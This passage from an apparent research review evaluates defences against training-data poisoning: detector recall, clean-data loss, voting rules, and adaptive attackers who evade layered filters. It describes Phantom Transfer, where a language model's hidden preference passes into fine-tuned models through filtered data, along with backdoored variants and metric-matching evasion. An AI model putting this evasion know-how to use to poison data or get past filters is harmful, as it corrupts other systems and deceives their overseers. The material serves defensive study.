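A filter for spoken commands had a similar false alarm rate. The filter, from *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), groups recordings by sound and discards any whose label differs from the most common label in its group. With no poison present, it removed 5.5% of the recordings, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. Against the standard attack, discarding recordings only from the class with the most suspicious ones reduced the loss of clean recordings from 5.5% to 0.3%. But when the attacker poisoned a small class, this rule selected the wrong class and removed none of the poison.

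An average clean loss can hide much larger losses in rare classes. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained three kinds of classifier on part of a dataset and removed examples from the rest when at least two of them disagreed with the label. One dataset recorded the severity of bush fires in Australia, and most days had no fire. Before they added any errors, the filter removed 16% of the days without a fire and 95% of the days with one. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but the filter left almost no examples of fires to train a model on.

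*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) describes a malware filter that applies the union rule to poisoned data. Security companies retrain their malware detectors on a constant stream of new files, and an attacker can disguise malware with parts of harmless programs so that it enters the training set as "benign". The filter uses three models to examine each file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three models agree.

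Against heavily modified malware, the structural model alone caught 94.2% of the poison, while the other two models caught 25.0% and 18.4%. Together the three caught 95.6%, only 1.4 points more than the structural model alone. They would have caught 96.5% if their misses had been independent. The pipeline also discarded 15.5% of the clean data. In a separate test, the byte-statistics model alone had a false positive rate of 17.6%, which is higher than the whole pipeline's clean loss. That would be impossible on the same files under the union rule, so the two figures must describe different data.

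The 95.6% also refers to an attack that did little damage. Without the filter, the heavily modified files lowered the malware detector's recall from 94.7% to 93.1%, while a subtler version with fewer than half as many poisoned files lowered it to 86.0%. The detector's false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, so a stricter threshold probably caused much of that larger drop in recall.

The most wasteful result comes from the comparison in *SAGE* (October 2026). EPIC, which drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of the others, removed about 40,000 of the 100,000 images in Tiny ImageNet and found 87 of the 250 poisoned ones. Deleting 40,000 images at random would have found about 100. The attack succeeded in 30% of trials with or without EPIC, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7% with EPIC.

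SAGE's own method compares each image with a few that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. It removed 187 images, 126 of them poisoned, and attack success fell to 10%. There were only 20 trials, so this was a drop from six successes to two.

### Poison that gets through

SAGE's method weakened the attack while finding only half the poison. With ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison, but attack success was still 94.0%, compared with 93.1% with no defence. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained models on several versions of the dataset.

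| Removed before training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard flagged | 79.0% |
| The same number of random clean pairs | 94.4% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |

The missed poison was enough to keep the attack working. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, of which 78 would have remained. Removing clean pairs may have helped the attacker by making the remaining poison a larger share of the data. But each result comes from a single training run, and the attack's success rate with no defence was 93.1% in the main comparison and 81.2% here, so differences of ten points may be chance.

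Filters with nearly the same recall can also differ in how much they reduce attack success. On this attack, CLIPScore found 93.7% of the poison and lowered attack success by 46 points, while VDC found 93.8% and did not lower it. Attack success may therefore depend as much on which examples a filter misses as on how many it misses. If TraceGuard and CLIPScore missed poison independently, running both would leave about five of the 900 poisoned pairs. If TraceGuard also missed every pair that CLIPScore missed, 57 would remain, and the attack might still work.

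If an attack needs more than T poisoned items and the attacker plants N, the pipeline needs a recall of at least

1 − T/N

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to poison the model. If we therefore let at most T = 100 remain, the pipeline would need 60% recall to stop an attacker who plants 250 documents and 99% to stop one who plants 10,000. The three specialists, with 95.5% recall, would leave about 450 of the 10,000.

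Thebaud and colleagues found similar effects with spoken commands, after an attacker poisoned about 5,400 recordings. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the filter removed 97.6% of the poison, but the roughly 130 recordings that remained still let the attack succeed 22% of the time. When the trigger was a quiet clap, the filter removed 99.7%, and the success rate fell to 0.3%.

### Voting and agreement

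A defender can reduce false alarms by removing an item only when several detectors flag it. If all the detectors must agree and they err independently, recall is r₁r₂⋯rₙ and clean loss is f₁f₂⋯fₙ. The table compares three rules for the specialists described earlier and for three generalists that each have 80% recall on every family. Every detector has a 5% false positive rate.

| Remove an item if flagged by | Recall, specialists | Recall, generalists | Clean loss |
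|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 95.5% | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 9.3% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.2% | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Voting works for generalist detectors but not for specialists, because usually only one specialist can detect a given poison. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes a similar problem with coronavirus tests. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus itself, is likely to be negative. A doctor who required both a positive PCR test and a positive antibody test would miss many infections.

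Requiring detectors to agree also saves less clean data when their false alarms overlap. In Brodley and Friedl's test on satellite land-cover data with 3.5% of labels wrong, one classifier flagged 18% of the correct labels. If three classifiers had each done so independently, all three would have flagged the same correct label only 0.6% of the time. The actual figure was 6%, presumably because the same unusual examples confused all of them.

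| Wrong labels | Rule | Correct labels removed | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Two of three | 16% | 5% | 87.3% |
| 3.5% | All three | 6% | 14% | 87.4% |
| 29.4% | Two of three | 29% | 37% | 75.0% |
| 29.4% | All three | 10% | 66% | 72.9% |

The two rules worked equally well when there were few labeling errors, but when there were many, keeping mislabeled examples did more harm than discarding correctly labeled ones. These errors were random, and missed poison would do even more harm if it planted a backdoor.

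Requiring detectors to agree can also reduce recall without any benefit. In one run on chest X-rays, Tamang's clustering detector caught all the poison and flagged no clean images. Recall fell to 61.7% when flagged images also had to rank in the top 10% of their class by spectral signature score. The cutoff itself limits recall, because if 16% of a class is poisoned, the top 10% can hold at most about 62% of the poison.

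TraceGuard's rank agreement counts how many rankings place an example near the top. It is more forgiving than a vote because one ranking can supply the order while the others help set the cutoff. But rankings are relative, so even a dataset with no poison has a top tenth. If no cutoff stands out, TraceGuard removes the top 1% of a ranking, so it always removes something. Its results on mixed attacks showed that it can also miss a second attack that the union rule might have caught.

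A compromise is to require agreement within each attack family and use the union rule across families. Suppose each of the three specialists gets a partner with the same error rates, and the pipeline removes an item only if both members of a pair flag it. If all six detectors err independently, recall is 90.3% for each family and clean loss is 0.7%, compared with 95.5% and 14.3% for the original three. If the partners are fixed detectors, they add little computation, because each runs only on the roughly 5% of items its specialist flags. The pipeline will lose much more clean data if the errors aren't independent and paired detectors' false alarms overlap as much as those of Brodley and Friedl's classifiers did.

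### Evaluating a whole pipeline

An evaluation should report recall separately for each attack family, along with clean loss on both poisoned and poison-free data. It should also break clean loss down by class and by source, as the bush fire and CC3M cases show. Recall and clean loss don't show whether the attack still works, so the evaluator also has to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure attack success.

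Testing a filter by retraining the model requires a control. In the SAGE comparison, a neighbour check called Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including only 39 of the 500 poisoned ones, yet the success rate of one attack fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, far more than losing 225 images should cause. The team probably trained the defended models differently from the undefended ones, which may have weakened the attack by itself. Training a model the same way after deleting 225 random images would show whether it did.

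A model trained with all the poison removed is another useful control. When Li and colleagues removed from the Shadowcast dataset only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, and kept every clean example, accuracy on ordinary inputs still fell from 90.2% to 69.7%. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the drop to false alarms.

A detector's total overhead should include human work as well as computation. SAGE's method screens 50,000 images in four minutes, but for CIFAR-10 it first needs 20 verified clean images and two confirmed poisons. The paper cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of this kind of poison. If 1% of images are poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of those, they would have to examine about 1,400 random images to find two. Against the same attack where Deep k-NN found 39 poisons, SAGE's method and EPIC both reduced the attack's success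 rate to 5%, but SAGE's removed 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174. Which is preferable depends on whether inspectors or data are scarcer.

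## How pipelines hold up against attackers who know them

Most published recalls come from standard attacks, not from adaptive attackers, who design the poison to evade the detectors under test.

The argument for layers is that they leave such an attacker fewer options. Write Eᵢ for the set of possible poisoned items that fixed detector i would pass. Under the union rule, the attacker has to choose items from

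E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ

Adding a detector can only shrink the set of attacks that evade every detector, so the most damaging attack left can't be stronger than before. It may be much weaker if the detectors look for the same features that make the poison effective. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this an "adversarial dilemma", in which the attacker has to give up some effectiveness to look normal.

Layering detectors leaves an attacker fewer kinds of poison to choose from, but some may still work, and the attacker needs only one that every stage misses. Three independent detectors with 80% recall together catch 99.2% of a standard attack's poison. However, an attacker who can predict which items they will flag will plant only items like the 0.8% that pass, and the pipeline's recall could fall to zero.

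Letting the first stage clear items makes evasion easier, because the attacker then has to fool only that stage, which is usually the detector that uses the least compute. A defender can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of the cleared items to a later stage. Suppose the first stage clears 900,000 items, including all 250 of an attacker's poisoned documents, and the defender checks 1% of them with a detector that has 90% recall. The detector would catch about two poisoned documents on average and would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. This could reveal the attack but wouldn't stop it. With a 1% false positive rate, the check would also raise about 90 false alarms, so people would have to inspect everything it flagged.

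### Matching several metrics at once

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested the argument for layers in 2023 with MESAS, which checks six metrics of each client's model. Their attacker knew the server's code and trained malicious models to look normal on several metrics at once. This attacker defeated all nine rival defences they evaluated. FoolsGold, for example, had limited the pixel-trigger backdoor to a 1.9% success rate. When the backdoor was adapted to FoolsGold, its success rate rose to 63.5%, the same as with no defence, while MESAS held it to 2.0%.

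The attacker then tried to evade MESAS itself. The malicious models could match honest ones on four metrics: the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance, and the smallest and largest parameter changes. But they stood out on the other two, the variance of the parameters and the number of parameters that had increased. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, which severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, but they never matched all six metrics.

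Accuracy fell on the fifth metric, as the argument for layers predicts, but the sixth metric held for a different reason. It is a count, so a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves it the same, and ordinary training gives no indication of which way to adjust the model. The attacker may therefore have failed because of this training method's limits, and effective poison might not need an unusual count. Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that someone may find a better way to adapt to many metrics. A year later, *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* presented an automated method for keeping several metrics within their normal ranges, and described it as a challenge to defences that rely on multiple metrics.

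Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, make a more general argument against relying on detectors alone in federated learning. They describe a backdoor by δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detectors work best when δ is large. Repairing the combined model by training it further on a small trusted dataset works best when δ is small, because there is less to undo. If detection stops every backdoor with δ above δ₁ and repair removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂, an attack can succeed only if

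δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁

Suppose an outlier detector stops everything above 3. A second one that stops everything above 3.5 adds nothing, but a repair step that removes everything below 2 leaves the attacker only the range from 2 to 3. If the repair step removed everything up to 3, the attacker would have no range left.

Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knew the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending any malicious ones. The attacker broke 13 existing defences, some of which already combined several techniques, and never needed more than four of the 20 clients, sometimes only one. Three combinations of an existing defence with the repair step withstood every attack in the study. The defences in these combinations included Krum and Flame, which had failed against several backdoors in the MESAS tests, so the repair step probably accounts for much of their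 resistance.

The reasoning behind the two thresholds is informal, and a single distance ignores the direction of an update. The repair step also needs trusted data on the server, for example 2,000 images when the average client has 2,400. Still, the results suggest that a defender gains more from adding a different kind of defence than from adding another outlier detector.

### When evasion weakens the attack

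Evading a detector hinders the attack only if the detector measures a property that the attack needs. TraceGuard, by Li and colleagues, was designed with this in mind, unlike filters that only compare each image with its caption.

In tests of TraceGuard, attackers who knew exactly how it worked changed the poison's images, its wording or both. Changing only the wording of BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav left recall at 100%. Changing both images and wording reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no defence from 87.4% to 8.1%.

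TraceGuard fared worse against a reworded version of the Text-Guided Backdoor, which relies on a trigger word. The rewording reduced TraceGuard's recall to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In a separate test, the original attack succeeded 31% of the time without filtering, so the reworded version kept about half of that effect despite TraceGuard. Varied wording probably hides the repeated phrases that normally expose this attack while leaving the model enough to learn from.

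Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE against three attacks designed to weaken it. All three altered the images so that they seemed to fit the false captions, which makes the poisoned pairs harder for the first stage to detect. Two also made the captions more varied, to weaken the second stage. The middle column of the table shows the probability that CASCADE rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one.

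| Attack | Correct ranking | Clean pairs flagged when all poison is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks, average of nine | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Altered images | 95.8% | 8.8% |
| Altered images, paraphrased captions | 94.8% | 11.0% |
| Altered images, newly written captions | 93.9% | 11.4% |

Catching all the poison in a dataset the size of CC3M (3.3 million pairs) would mean discarding about 370,000 clean pairs in the worst adaptive case, compared with an average of about 190,000 for standard attacks. That is a moderate loss, but the adaptive attacks may not have been as strong as they could be. BadCLIP, one of the nine standard attacks, was harder to detect than any of the adaptive ones, and CASCADE had to flag 15.4% of clean pairs to catch it.

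Chen and colleagues suggest that the first stage held up because it relies on a separate captioning network, while the attacker had optimised the images against CLIP. An attacker who knew the whole pipeline could account for that network too. Because the second stage learns from the pairs that the first selects, misleading the first stage can weaken both.

### Detectors fitted to poisoned data

An attacker can avoid the patterns a fixed detector flags but can't change the detector itself. With a dataset-level detector, the attacker supplies some of the data that determines which examples are flagged. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* measures this effect by comparing two versions of a filter that removes examples too far from their class average. One version uses the true class averages, which a real defender wouldn't know, and the other estimates them from the poisoned data.

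Poisoned examples can weaken a filter by shifting the average it relies on. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean examples with an average score of 0, and the filter keeps any example within 3 of the class average. If the filter uses the clean average, a poisoned example can score at most 3 and still be kept. If it estimates the average after an attacker has added 300 examples, all with score x, the estimate is 300x/1,300, or about 0.23x. The poison is then only 0.77x away from the estimated average, so it can score up to 3.9. With 50 poisoned examples, the limit would be 3.15.

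In the experiments, the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data.

| Task | Error with true averages | Guaranteed limit with true averages | Error with estimated averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |

The damage was much greater than the simplified case suggests because the filter also measured distance along the line joining the two class averages. The poison turned this line by shifting an average, so the filter accepted examples on the wrong side of the other class. Both tasks were still safe with estimated averages when poison was at most 5% of the clean data.

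A fixed filter isn't always enough either. On film reviews, an attack that got past the filter based on the true averages raised the error from 12% to 23% using only 3% poison. The reviews had about 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gave the attacker far more room to hide harmful examples.

MESAS limits the problem by comparing clients with the median, which a minority can't move very far. If the clean scores in the simplified case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 300 poisoned examples could move the median by only about 0.4, however extreme their scores were.

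Running a fixed filter first can remove some of the poison that would distort a dataset-level detector's estimates. But an attacker who knows the filter will design the poison to pass it, so the defender can't count on this.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present the clearest case of poison that survives many filters. They used a language model with a hidden preference for a target, such as the United Kingdom, to write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed answers that mentioned the target or visibly favoured it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, but models fine-tuned on them still came to favour the target.

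The team tested 11 data-level defences:

- Random deletion of 10% of the examples, as a control
- Two word-frequency filters, one of them calibrated on a clean version of the same dataset
- Two language-model judges, one of which knew the target and how the attack worked
- Paraphrasing of every answer by another model
- Four detectors that look for clusters or outliers among vectors representing the examples, including activation clustering and spectral signatures
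- A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison

The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge each caught all the poison in an older attack that used an odd trigger word, and the informed judge caught all of it in four other datasets. But on Phantom Transfer, none of the four filters, basic or informed, flagged more than 5.8% of the examples. That is about as many as they would flag by mistake, since the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and the basic judge flagged 7.8%.

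The next table shows how often one model, GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on the defended data, named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Spectral signatures | Classifier trained on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 72% | 34% |
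| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three targets, and the classifier stopped the attack when the target was Stalin. But no defence worked for all four targets, and a real defender wouldn't have samples of the poison to train a classifier on.

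Two features of the experiment made detection especially hard. Draganov and colleagues had already screened the poison with the same language model that later served as the informed judge, so the judge was largely repeating a check that the data had passed. Every example in these tests was also poisoned, so the clustering and outlier detectors had no clean examples to compare with the poison. The results are weaker evidence about how detectors perform against an attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset.

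Phantom Transfer's strength depended on the share of the dataset that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with a nearly constant number of documents regardless of dataset size. Phantom Transfer is therefore mainly a danger to someone who gets a large part of a fine-tuning dataset from an untrustworthy source.

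Adding more filters would do little against an attack if they flag poisoned examples no more often than clean ones. Suppose ten filters each independently flag 5% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones. Under the union rule, which deletes any example that at least one filter flags, they would remove about 40% of the dataset but leave the share of poison in the rest about the same. If that share determines the attack's strength, the defender would lose all that data for almost no protection.

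A check that examines the trained model instead of its data may do better. Draganov and colleagues asked trained models direct questions about their preferences and had another model look for anything odd in the answers. This check flagged a problem in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests of a model trained on clean data. It was much less effective against a backdoored version of the attack, in which the preference appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned a trigger. The informed judge and paraphrasing had also failed to stop that version, even though half of its training data was clean. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data filters with records of where the data came from, audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internal workings.

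### Forcing escalation

An attacker might also try to make a pipeline too expensive to run by flooding it with items that the first stage would flag as suspicious, whether or not they are poisonous. Later stages would have to check these items, which would remove much of the savings from clearing items early.

In the earlier example of early clearing, the first stage escalates 100,000 of a million items to a detector that uses 100 units per item, and the total is 11 million units. If an attacker makes the dataset 10% larger by adding 100,000 items, and the first stage escalates them all, the total nearly doubles to 21.1 million. Under the union rule, the same items would raise the total by only about 10%, because almost every item already goes through both detectors.

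The effect could be larger in a system that escalates many items at once. In the retrieval filter TRIS, an attacker whose documents triggered the slow third layer on all the harder questions would raise the average delay from at most 4 seconds to at least 16. In CustodianFL, where a single suspicious client triggers the second check, the main harm would be the loss of updates from honest clients.

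These figures are calculations from the designs. No published work appears to have measured forced escalation against poisoning detectors, so it isn't clear how easily an attacker could cause it. A defender could cap the number of items escalated from each data source, but would still have to decide what to do with the excess. Clearing those items would give the attacker a way to get poisoned data through, and deleting them would discard clean data from any honest source that exceeded its cap.
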